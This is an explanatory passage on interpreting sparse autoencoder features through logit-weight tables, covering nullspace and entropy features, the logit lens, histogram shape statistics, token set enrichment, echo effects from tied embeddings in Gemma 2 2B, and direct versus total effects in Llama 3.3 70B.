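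Nullspace features have logit tables with almost no information, yet some of them affect predictions for the whole vocabulary. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix nearly has one. They ranked 768 perpendicular directions by how much the matrix scales each one, from most to least. The scaling drops sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have very little influence on the logits.

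A feature that writes only into such directions has a logit weight close to zero for every token. Its logit table lists very small numbers next to more or less arbitrary tokens. Sun and colleagues found that the nullspace features in Gemma 2 2B typically promoted tokens that the model had barely learned during training.

Such a feature can still make the residual stream vector longer, and the final normalisation divides by a number that depends on that length. Let $r$ be the residual stream vector without the feature. Suppose the feature adds a vector of length $a$ that is perpendicular to $r$ and has no effect on the logits through the unembedding. In Gemma, whose normalisation divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, each logit then becomes

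$$\ell'_v = \frac{\ell_v}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 / \lVert r \rVert^2}}$$

If $a$ is about 1.73 times the length of $r$, the denominator is 2 and every logit is halved. The table below shows the effect for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |

The probability of the most likely token falls from 0.87 to 0.67, although the feature's logit weights are all zero, and the ranking of the tokens stays the same. The effect is much weaker if the contribution $a$ is only half the length of $r$. The logits then shrink by about 11%, and the top token's probability falls only to 0.84.

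Stolfo and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in individual neurons. They looked in the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights but little effect on the relative sizes of the logits. Because weight decay penalises large weights during training, they reasoned that these neurons must be useful in some other way.

To test this, they fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the ablation with the scale of the final normalisation held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six neurons of the suspected type, known as entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale held fixed, in some cases only a small fraction of what it had been.

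Researchers have found similar entropy neurons in other models, including Llama 2 7B, where ablating them changed the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction. When text repeats, a model can become very confident that the repetition will continue. Entropy neurons reduce this confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

Sun and colleagues found the same mechanism in SAE features. Features 13748 and 14325 are an opposite pair at layer 25. Their combined activation correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the vocabulary. Removing the pair's direction lowers the entropy, so the model becomes more confident. The effect is much smaller when the normalisation scale is held fixed.

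Other nullspace features had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these may be related to attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their content. At layer 25, no later layer can turn such a feature's output into a form that the unembedding maps to logits, but in earlier layers that is possible. An almost empty logit table therefore doesn't show whether a feature controls confidence, affects a later layer or does very little. Ablation can help distinguish these cases, especially if the researcher repeats it with the normalisation scale held fixed.

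## GPT-2 small, layer 8: the whole logit distribution against the top ten tokens

Some features slightly raise or lower the logits of thousands of tokens that share a simple property, such as a leading space. This effect is clear across the whole distribution, but a list of ten tokens doesn't reveal it because the most extreme examples may look unrelated. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia's creator, Johnny Lin, looked for such features by studying the whole logit-weight histogram.

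The study used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its SAE has 24,576 features and takes in the residual stream just before layer 8, after eight of the 12 layers have added their output. The 20 tokens in a logit table are 0.04% of the vocabulary.

### The logit lens

Logit weights at layer 8 rely on the logit lens, which treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it came from the end. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. The original method applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the whole residual stream vector after a middle layer, to find the tokens with the highest logits. Bloom and Lin do the same with a single feature's decoder direction.

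In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and the final prediction often formed well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top prediction was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive".

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the unembedding can be used to read the middle layers. Each layer could rotate all the vectors it receives, which would preserve the information but make the unembedding useless there. The post gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. Weight decay also favors spreading a computation over many layers in small steps.

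Even in GPT-2, the logit lens misses some information. When a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicts the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranks low until the last few layers. The word is available somewhere in the model, in a form that the lens doesn't pick up at that position. The lens can fail more broadly in other models, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it is unreliable for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. The paper also warns of representational drift, where the same feature may have different directions in different layers. An unreadable logit table at layer 8 could mean that the feature has little to do with the next token, or only that the lens doesn't work for it.

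### Three measures of a histogram's shape

Bloom and Lin describe each logit-weight histogram with three standard statistics. If feature $i$ has weights $w_{i,v}$ for $V$ tokens, with mean $\mu_i$, they are

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (w_{i,v}-\mu_i)^2}$$

$$\text{skewness}_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{w_{i,v}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis}_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v \left(\frac{w_{i,v}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^4$$

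The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ measures how wide the histogram is. Skewness is positive if the longer tail is on the right and negative if on the left. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It uses the fourth power of each token's distance from the mean, so one token ten standard deviations away adds as much as 10,000 tokens one standard deviation away.

The table below starts with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 1 and then moves some of the tokens.

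| Invented histogram | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One token in 1,000 moved up by 10 | 1.05 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| One token in 1,000 moved down by 10 | 1.05 | −0.9 | 11.2 |
| One token in three moved up by 4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) introduced this way of sorting model components and applied it to individual neurons. The second row of the table is like the paper's prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. The third row is like its suppression neurons, one of which lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. The last row resembles a partition neuron, which divides the vocabulary into two large groups and raises the logits of one while lowering those of the other.

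Bloom and Lin found similar types among SAE features, plus one they call local context features.

| Type | Shape of the histogram | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, often with a low standard deviation | Raises a few specific tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, medium standard deviation | Raises a class of tokens, such as digits or verbs of one form |
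| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Separates tokens by leading space or capital letter |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Lowers a large set of tokens, much like a partition feature but more lopsided |

The two schemes don't match exactly, because suppression neurons have high kurtosis while suppression features have low kurtosis. Bloom and Lin also doubt that there is a clear boundary between suppression and partition features.

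The make-up of the vocabulary supports that doubt. About two-thirds of GPT-2's tokens (33,135) start with a space. A feature that raises the logits of tokens without a space moves the smaller group up, which gives positive skewness, as in the last row of the first table. A feature that lowers them gives negative skewness. The first would count as a partition feature and the second as a suppression feature, although both distinguish the same two groups.

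Feature 4594, which Bloom and Lin use as an example of suppression, seems to be of the second kind. On Neuronpedia, its ten lowest tokens are fragments without a leading space, such as "oval", "umen" and "aris", while its ten highest all begin with a space, including "␣flush" and "␣bounce".

The cutoffs between types are also partly arbitrary. Bloom and Lin place prediction features at standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.07, but this range would double if all the weights doubled. *Universal Neurons* doesn't establish cutoffs for other models either. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) applied that paper's scheme to neurons with a more complicated activation function by fixing the number of partition neurons at 1,000 and using the resulting variance as the threshold.

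Kurtosis carries some information about meaning. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B. But a few tokens that the model barely saw in training can distort kurtosis measurements because their vectors have extreme lengths. Avrahamy and colleagues exclude these "glitch tokens" when they search for directions with high kurtosis.

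### Feature 4467: the effect of a leading space

Feature 4467 is the clearest case of a histogram that explains a puzzling table. Neuronpedia lists these tokens at the two ends:

| Highest | Logit weight | Lowest | Logit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| nor | 1.32 | ␣Clause | −0.94 |
| facebook | 1.22 | ␣Coalition | −0.87 |
| sorry | 1.19 | ␣Labour | −0.86 |
| subject | 1.18 | ␣Gul | −0.85 |
| cause | 1.18 | ␣Par | −0.84 |

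The feature's main direct effect is to make tokens without a leading space more likely to come next. Bloom and Lin divided the histogram into tokens that start with a space and tokens that don't, and the two groups form separate peaks, with the tokens that lack a space on the right. This pattern is easy to miss from the words alone, because those on the left have no common subject and someone looking for one on the right might settle on British politics.

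The table contains the clue, but it is easy to miss. None of the ten highest tokens starts with a space, while all ten of the lowest do. If the highest tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary, the chance that none would start with a space would be about one in 50,000. The highest tokens are also all in lower case, while the lowest all start with a capital, so the table alone can't show whether the leading space or the capitalisation matters more.

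The feature has two automatic labels, "paragraph separators that come in pairs" and one about numerical values or dates. Neither mentions spaces, but the first could still be a good description of where the feature fires, because a word that follows a line break usually has no leading space.

### Token set enrichment, step by step

Dividing the histogram works only if someone already suspects the right property. To test many properties at once, Bloom and Lin adapted gene set enrichment analysis, which biologists use to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active, for example in patients with a disease. Token set enrichment replaces genes with tokens and gene activity with logit weights.

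Computing an enrichment score starts with choosing a set of tokens, such as all tokens in capital letters, and ranking the whole vocabulary by the feature's logit weights. A running sum starts at zero and moves down the ranking, rising at each token in the set and falling at each token outside it. In the simplest version, each of the $n$ tokens in the set adds $1/n$ and each of the other $V-n$ tokens in the vocabulary subtracts $1/(V-n)$, so the sum ends at zero. The enrichment score is the running sum's value at its farthest point from zero.

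Take an invented vocabulary of eight tokens, three of them in capitals. Each capitalised token adds 1/3, and each other token subtracts 1/5.

| Rank | Token | In the set? | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ␣WA | Yes | 0.33 |
| 2 | ␣NET | Yes | 0.67 |
| 3 | ␣dog | No | 0.47 |
| 4 | ␣SEA | Yes | 0.80 |
| 5 | ␣run | No | 0.60 |
| 6 | ␣blue | No | 0.40 |
| 7 | ing | No | 0.20 |
| 8 | ␣the | No | 0.00 |

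The score is 0.80. It would be 1 if the three capitalised tokens ranked in the top three places and −1 if they ranked in the bottom three. If they were spread evenly over the ranking, the score would be closer to zero.

A score of 0.80 isn't strong evidence in such a small vocabulary. There are 56 ways to place three tokens in eight positions, and four of them give a score of at least 0.80, so chance alone would produce such a score 7% of the time (a p-value of 0.07). Bloom and Lin did not calculate p-values because they considered that level of rigour inappropriate for such an early stage of the work.

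Bloom and Lin also skipped the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those that pass a test. One of their searches compared 5,000 features with five token sets, which gave 25,000 scores. If none of the features were related to the sets, about 250 scores would still pass a test at the 1% level. They set no threshold and labeled only the three highest-scoring features for each set.

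Shuffling the tokens to get p-values, as in the example, would probably make too many results look significant. Similar tokens tend to have similar unembedding columns, so even a random direction may raise or lower many all-capital tokens together. Comparing against the scores of random directions would account for this.

### Features 89 and 2896: what the enrichment scores add

The ten highest tokens for feature 89 on Neuronpedia are "␣WA", "␣HI", "␣MI", "␣FL", "␣DE", "␣SC", "␣SEA", "␣FR", "␣ON" and "␣NET". Six are abbreviations of American states, and eight have two letters. A reader could reasonably conclude that the feature promotes state abbreviations, or two-letter abbreviations in general.

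The feature's high enrichment score for the set of all 2,775 tokens in capital letters suggests a broader effect, and the divided histogram shows that it raises the logits of many of them. Bloom and Lin also looked at texts on which the feature fires, where it seems to improve the model's predictions before all-capital text, not only before two-letter tokens. The top ten tokens are correct but too narrow, because they are the most extreme members of a much larger group.

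For feature 2896, the enrichment score itself was misleading. Bloom and Lin compared scores for the 300 most common American boys' names with scores for the 300 most common girls' names, and feature 2896 stood out for scoring much higher on boys' names. But its most promoted tokens are not common boys' names. Neuronpedia lists "HAEL", "␣Rodrigo", "␣Mr", "␣businessman" and "uterte" at the top, and "␣preacher" and "␣rapper" further down.

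The example texts and some prompts the researchers wrote suggest that the feature often fires on punctuation after a male pronoun such as "he" or "his". A plausible interpretation is that it encodes that the text is about a man, which makes men's names and titles more likely to follow. One of its automatic labels mentions punctuation but not gender. Someone who saw only the enrichment score would expect the feature to fire on names.

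### Problems with the token sets

Enrichment can detect only properties for which someone has made a token set in advance, and the sets can be wrong. Bloom and Lin used a part-of-speech tagger to make a set of verbs ending in "-ing", and feature 5382 had the highest score for it. A few members of the set, including "␣Viking", "Ring" and "String", had much lower weights than the rest. The tagger had mislabelled them as verbs.

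Overlap between sets causes a different problem. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs. Many English verbs use the same form for both, as in "she walked" and "she has walked", so a feature that promotes one set will usually promote much of the other. Only verbs with two different forms, such as "began" and "begun" or "saw" and "seen", can separate the sets, and Bloom and Lin did not test those verbs on their own. Biologists have a similar problem. Overlapping sets can produce redundant results, according to the documentation for *ttgsea*, a Bioconductor package for gene analysis.

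### How common readable lists are

Bloom and Lin did not count the features of each type or study other layers in detail. Liu and Deng (2026) provide a related count for SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They test whether a feature's ten highest tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and whether its logits are concentrated on a few tokens.

On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B pass all three tests. The share is lower in the middle layers than at either end. In Llama 3.1 8B it is close to zero in the first layers and rises to over 50% in the last.

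These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass any single test by design. The pattern across layers is more reliable, since it changed little when they used stricter or looser cutoffs. Another language model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether the tokens belonged together without being given the test results, and its judgments largely matched those results.

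A feature that fails these tests may still have a simple effect on the logits. Feature 4467 would probably fail, because "nor", "facebook" and "sorry" are not similar in spelling or meaning. The count includes features whose top tokens form a recognisable group of words, but leaves out those that act on a broad formal property.

Bloom and Lin also did not compare direct effects with total effects, which include how the four remaining layers respond. They list this comparison as future work and warn against reading too much into the direct effect. *Query Lens* (2026) extends the logit lens to include effects that pass through later parts of the model. Its abstract reports coherent tokens for features that are unreadable with the ordinary lens.

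### When suppressed tokens mean something

According to Bloom and Lin, a feature's promoted and suppressed tokens are rarely both interpretable. Their example of a typical feature, 6649, promotes words related to statistics, but its suppressed tokens have no readable theme. Feature 2896 is a plausible exception, since nine of its ten most suppressed tokens relate to women, including "␣girls", "␣sisters" and "␣womb". Its histogram has no negative skewness, so the shape statistics would not have identified this pattern.

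Negative skewness doesn't guarantee a useful list either. Feature 2800 is in Bloom and Lin's collection of suppression features, and its suppressed tokens have weights of larger magnitude than its promoted ones. But on Neuronpedia, all ten of its lowest tokens have the same weight, −0.61. They include accented letters and strings such as "␣TheNitrome", "␣RandomRedditor" and "rawdownload". These look like glitch tokens. If the model hardly ever saw them in training, their vectors may have stayed nearly identical, which would explain the tie. In that case, the list contains little information about the feature.

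The training loss is a reason to expect fewer meaningful suppressed tokens than promoted ones. As with the PLOS ONE features, changing the score of a very unlikely token hardly affects the loss. Suppose a feature lowers one token's logit by 3 and a different token comes next. The loss falls by 0.21 if the suppressed token had a probability of 20%, but only by about 0.00001 if it had a probability of 0.001%. Suppression is therefore useful only for the few tokens to which the model would otherwise assign a high probability.

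The behaviour of suppression neurons fits this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire where a year is plausible. The researchers suggest that suppression neurons correct other neurons that promote the same tokens, so that the model doesn't become too confident. A clear list of suppressed tokens may therefore show what is likely to come next, rather than what the context rules out.

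The layer also matters. In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them only near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in the Pythia models. If SAE features follow this pattern, layer 8 of 12 is too early for many meaningful lists of suppressed tokens, and Bloom and Lin's remark may not apply to the last layers. We can't settle this from Liu and Deng's count, because their tests cover only the promoted tokens.

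## The word "density" in Gemma 2 2B: tables that repeat the input token

A feature's list of promoted tokens may only repeat the word the model has just read, rather than predict the next one. In Gemma 2 2B, several features for the word "density" have "density" or "densities" at the top of their logit tables, although the word seldom appears twice in a row.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs for each of this model's 26 layers in *Gemma Scope*, so each dictionary has its own "density" feature with its own number. The table below lists eight of these features, from dictionaries of 16,384 features.

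| Layer | Feature | Highest token | Weight of "␣density" | Lowest weight of any token | Firing density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14906 | ␣density | 1.08 | −0.66 | 0.085% |
| 2 | 6491 | ␣density | 3.63 | −0.67 | 0.097% |
| 3 | 1963 | ␣density | 3.19 | −0.65 | 0.103% |
| 11 | 12817 | ␣density | 1.45 | −0.81 | 0.200% |
| 12 | 6859 | ␣densities | 1.47 | −0.77 | 0.216% |
| 13 | 14386 | ␣densities | 1.30 | −0.74 | 0.238% |
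| 16 | 6548 | ␣densities | 0.84 | −0.68 | 0.384% |
| 17 | 10156 | ␣DEN | at most 0.98 | −0.64 | 0.295% |

At layer 12, "␣densities" and "␣density" have the same rounded weight. The theme is clearest on Neuronpedia's page for layer 2, where all ten promoted tokens are forms of the word, including Chinese, Spanish and French ones. The page for layer 3 is nearly identical. The page for layer 11 includes "␣DEN" and "␣Dens", and the page for layer 13 also lists the surname "␣Denison" with them. At layer 16, "packs", "Denny" and "␣Pack" are within 0.07 of the top entry. The table for layer 17 starts with "␣DEN", "␣Den", "Den" and "␣den", and its ten tokens no longer include "␣density".

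### Where these features fire

All eight features have labels about density, such as "references to density in a scientific context". The labeling method uses a feature's activations but not its promoted tokens (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*), so the labels' agreement with the tables is informative.

The method relies mostly on the tokens with the strongest activation. If a feature fired just before "density", on words such as "population", its label would more likely be about those words. The labels therefore suggest that these features fire on "density" itself. The evidence is weakest for layer 1, where Neuronpedia's label mentions electron and particle density and the promoted tokens include "␣electron". That feature may also fire on "electron" in "electron density".

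The labels describe the strongest firings and leave out much of the rest. The layer 16 feature has a firing density of 0.384%, or about one token in 260, which is far more often than the word "density" appears. It must also fire on other tokens, which its label doesn't identify.

### How a detected token gets to the top of the table

Besides its unembedding column $u_v$, each token $v$ has an input embedding $e_v$, the vector the model looks up when it reads the token. Some models have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix for both, so $u_v = e_v$.

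Suppose an early feature detects token $x$, and its decoder direction is simply the token's input embedding scaled to length one. With tied embeddings, its logit weight for any token $v$ is

$$w_{i,v} = d_i \cdot u_v = \frac{e_x \cdot e_v}{\lVert e_x \rVert} = \lVert e_v \rVert \cos(e_x, e_v)$$

For $x$ itself the cosine is 1, so the weight is the length of its embedding. Another token can score higher only if its embedding is longer and points in a similar direction. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so they come next in the list.

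The example below uses invented embeddings with three coordinates. The feature's decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the same direction as the input embedding of "density". The last two columns are for a model with a separate output matrix.

| Token | Input embedding | Logit weight if tied | Separate output vector | Logit weight if untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| density | (1.6, 1.2, 0) | 2.00 | (0.6, −0.8, 1.5) | 0.00 |
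| densities | (1.6, 0.9, 0.5) | 1.82 | (0.2, −0.6, 1.6) | −0.20 |
| of | (0.3, −0.4, 1.9) | 0.00 | (1.2, 0.9, −0.5) | 1.50 |
| banana | (−0.6, 0.2, −1.5) | −0.36 | (−0.3, 0.4, 1.2) | 0.00 |

The feature detects the same word in both cases. With tied embeddings, the table repeats that word, while the untied model can learn output vectors that favour a likely next word, such as "of".

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists tied embeddings for all three model sizes. The parameter count is consistent with this, since the 2B model has 590,118,912 embedding parameters, exactly enough for one matrix of 256,128 tokens by 2,304 coordinates. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first generation, says the embeddings are tied to reduce the size of the model.

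### Embedding scaling and normalisation

Gemma's input vectors and output columns still differ in two ways. Gemma 2 2B multiplies each input embedding by 48, the square root of its number of coordinates, before the first layer. This lengthens the vector without changing its direction. A decoder direction has length one regardless, so the scaling affects the feature's activations but not its logit weights.

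The final normalisation can change the order of the tokens. It multiplies each coordinate $k$ by a learned factor, which the Gemma 2 code in EasyDeL, an open-source library, writes as one plus a weight $g_k$. The feature's logit weight then becomes

$$w_{i,v} = \sum_k (1+g_k)\, d_{i,k}\, e_{v,k}$$

If the factors are all positive, a direction copied from a token's embedding still has a positive weight for that token. But another token may have a larger weight if its embedding is large in the coordinates that the factors enlarge most.

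Whether a dashboard includes these factors depends on how the software loaded the model. The sample code for *SAEDashboard* uses a loading function that by default merges them into the unembedding. Decode Research's documentation for SAELens recommends a different function that leaves the original weights unchanged, so the product of the decoder direction and the unembedding omits the factors. Neuronpedia's feature pages list the text sample and the SAE's settings, but not the loading function.

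Gemma 2 also caps its final logits by replacing each logit $\ell$ with $30\tanh(\ell/30)$, so a logit of 20 becomes about 17.5. The cap preserves the order of the tokens but shrinks large differences between their logits. Logit tables don't include the cap.

### How much of the direction is an echo

The weights in the first table put a limit on how closely some of these features match the output column for "␣density". A logit weight can't exceed the length of the column, because the decoder direction has length one. The weight of 3.63 at layer 2 therefore means that the column is at least 3.63 long. If Neuronpedia loaded the model in the same way for every layer, the cosine between the column and the layer 12 feature is at most

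$$\frac{1.47}{3.63} \approx 0.40$$

At most 16% of that feature's squared length lies along the column. The rest may carry information about grammar or context, or information that only later layers use, and readers can't learn anything about it from "␣density" at the top of the table.

The limit for layer 1 is even lower, at 9%. This is surprising because layer 1 is the closest of the eight to the input, where a simple echo should be strongest. The feature may mix density with electrons, as its label suggests, or the early layers may rewrite the token's vector. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) treats the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP, rather than the raw input embedding, as the model's "effective embedding".

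Tied embeddings make it possible for the input token to top the table, but don't guarantee it. When *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* applied the logit lens to whole residual stream vectors in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. GPT-2 also has tied embeddings, but the logit lens often gave nonsense in its early layers.

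### A good hint and a poor prediction

A table like the one at layer 2 is a useful hint to what a feature detects. Someone without example texts could correctly guess from it that the feature is about density. The hint gets worse in later layers, and at layer 17 the same person might guess that the feature detects names that begin with "Den".

The table is usually wrong as a prediction of the next word, because the text after "density" is far more likely to continue with "of" or a comma than with another "density".

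A feature for the word "primary" at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model shows the difference. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the top five tokens in its logit-weight table are all forms of "primary", and that 82% of the tokens on which it fires most strongly are in the top 20. They increased its activation while the model continued the phrase "She saw a". A moderate increase made the model write about a teacher, and a large one made it repeat "school", with only an occasional "primary". The model continued as if it had just read "primary".

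This feature's direct effect raises "primary", but the later layers turn the same direction into a prediction of "school". A feature at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows the same pattern, even though it has a considerable effect on the output. Its table starts with forms of "contact", but steering with it produces "lenses", which ranks 18th and would be left out of a table of ten.

### When the repeated word is a real output

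The logit table can still describe something the model does later in the text. A passage that mentions density once is likely to mention it again. An attention head can copy the "density" direction from the first mention to a later position, where it raises the score of "density" as the next word. With tied embeddings, the head may not need to transform the direction first, because the model uses the same vector to represent the word as input and to score it as output.

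McDougall and colleagues studied such copying in GPT-2 small, another tied model. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model wrongly predict "love" again. In a sentence where John and Mary go shopping and Mary then hands some milk to someone, heads called name movers correctly copy "John" to the output.

The model also has a head that counteracts excessive copying. It looks back at a word the model is about to repeat and lowers that word's score. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. A "density" direction could therefore raise the word's score through one head and lower it through another. We can't tell from the logit weight of 3.63 which effect is larger, or whether any head in Gemma reads the feature.

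### Feature 18206: girls' names in GPT-2 small

An echo can also come from a word that has no embedding of its own. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, feature 18206 from the layer 8 dictionary for GPT-2 small had a much higher enrichment score for common girls' names than for boys' names. It also promotes names outside the 300 in the test set, such as "␣Nicole" and "␣Louise", so it seems to predict a girl's name.

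But the feature often fires on female names themselves, and most strongly on the second piece of a name that the tokeniser has split. For example, the tokeniser splits "Carole" into "␣Car" and "ole", and the feature fires on "ole". It doesn't fire on "ole" alone, but it does fire on "␣Carol", which is a single token.

The input embedding of "ole" can't explain this, because the same token has no effect on the feature without "␣Car" before it. The model must have combined the two pieces and recognised a name, a process called detokenisation. The result plausibly points in a direction shared by the embeddings of single-token girls' names, which would put those names at the top of the table because the input and output embeddings are tied. Bloom and Lin suggest something like detokenisation but say the tied embeddings make it unclear what is happening. The feature could also help predict a second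 given name, as in "Carole Lynn", or a later mention of the same woman.

### Checks that separate an echo from a prediction

The easiest check is to compare the feature's logit weights for the current token and the next one at every position where it fires. In "the density of the gas", the layer 2 feature has a weight of 3.63 for the current token, "␣density", while the next token, "␣of", is not among its ten highest. If the average weight is high for current tokens and close to zero for next tokens, the table mostly repeats the input token. High weights for next tokens would suggest a prediction, but the feature might still not contribute to it.

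The tokens that follow a feature's activations can also reveal a prediction that is missing from the logit table. Lin describes a transcoder feature at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B whose top logits are unrelated to the number 8. The token after each of its strongest activations is "8", and a newer labelling method that uses these tokens names the feature "say 8".

Ablation measures the feature's effect directly by removing it at "density" and comparing the model's predictions with and without it, both for the next token and at later positions. A drop in the score of "of" right after "density" would suggest that later layers use the feature to identify the current word. A drop in the score of "density" several words later would suggest copying. Ablation can underestimate a feature's role because other parts of the model compensate. When McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers, two heads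 that normally suppress copying accounted for 39% of the compensation because they had less copying to suppress.

Models with untied embeddings are a useful comparison because they lack the simple echo. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports the average cosine between each token's input and output vectors in two such models. It was 0.012 in OLMo-1B-0724 and −0.001 in Pythia 2.8B, so an input embedding left unchanged would give its own token almost no advantage. If "density" still topped the table of a "density" feature in one of these models, the layers before the feature would have had to write the word's output vector, which would be better evidence for copying or prediction.

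The two versions of OLMo-1B suit this test because they have the same core architecture and only one ties its embeddings. Their training data differs slightly, so a difference between their tables could have another cause. Many of the small models that researchers can study with little compute are tied, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Larger models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B are untied, so what readers learn from Gemma 2 2B's tables may not apply to them.

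## A layer 50 feature in Llama 3.3 70B: tables with no readable pattern

Feature 37828 has a logit table that neither repeats an input word nor suggests a next one. It comes from an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on the residual stream after layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta with 80 layers. Neuronpedia labels it "guidance on how to". It fires on 0.598% of tokens, or about 7,650 of the 1.28 million in the sample. Half of each list looks like this:

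| Highest | Logit weight | Lowest | Logit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ␣Contest | 0.07 | bytes B6 8C | −0.13 |
| ␣„ | 0.07 | .Formatter | −0.11 |
| ␣Gut | 0.07 | EMPLARY | −0.10 |
| uthor | 0.07 | byte 8D + ng | −0.09 |
| ␣" | 0.07 | byte 95 + ん | −0.09 |

All ten of the highest tokens have a weight of 0.07. Three contain a quotation mark or bytes that can begin one, but "␣Contest" and "␣Gut" don't fit that pattern. Six of the ten lowest tokens start in the middle of a character, because Llama's tokeniser can split characters into bytes. The last entry in the table, for example, is さん, the Japanese honorific "san", without its first two bytes.

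The same method produced this label and the short label "dashboard" for the Gemma feature, so the labelling model received both example texts and output tokens. Nothing in the logit table concerns guidance, so the label must come from the texts.

A feature at layer 7 of Qwen3 4B has a similar problem. It belongs to a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. Neuronpedia labels the feature "density", using a method whose name refers only to activations. It fires on 0.002% of tokens, or about 42 of 2.1 million. Its highest token is the Chinese character for "strange", at 0.30, followed by "␣elect" at 0.26. The Korean word for "life" and the fragment "BYTE" are also in the top ten. Unlike the "density" features in Gemma 2 2B, it doesn't echo its input. That is less surprising for a transcoder, because a transcoder reconstructs only what the MLP adds, and the word's own vector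 is already in the residual stream.

### Direct and total effect

A logit table measures only a feature's direct effect. Suppose a feature at layer $\ell$ has activation $f$ and decoder direction $d$. Each later layer $k$ adds an output $m_k$ to the residual stream, and this output can depend on the feature. If the final normalisation divides by a fixed number $\sigma$ and its learned factors are merged into the unembedding columns, the direct effect on the logit of token $v$ is

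$$\text{DE}_v = \frac{f\,(d \cdot u_v)}{\sigma}$$

The total effect also includes the changes in all later outputs:

$$\text{TE}_v = \text{DE}_v + \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{k>\ell} \big(m_k^{\text{with}} - m_k^{\text{without}}\big)\cdot u_v$$

The superscripts refer to running the model with and without the feature. The logit table omits the whole sum. (It also omits changes in $\sigma$, which matter most for features that control the model's confidence.)

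In an invented example, $\sigma = 1$, the feature's activation is 5 and its logit weight for "banana" is 0.02, so the direct effect is $5 \times 0.02 = +0.1$. A neuron in a later layer also receives 0.8 per unit of the feature's activation and lowers the "banana" logit by 0.5 per unit it receives. It therefore receives 4 and adds −2 to the logit, which makes the total effect −1.9. If "banana" had a probability of 20% without the feature and no other logit changed, the direct effect alone would raise it to 22%, but the total effect lowers it to 3.6%. A table that lists "banana" as promoted would correctly describe the direct effect, even though the feature makes "banana" less likely overall.

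The table also leaves out the feature's effects at later positions. A feature's vector stays at its own token unless an attention head carries information from it to another token, so it has no direct effect on later predictions. If feature 37828 helps the model start a numbered list of instructions ten tokens later, its logit weights can't show that.

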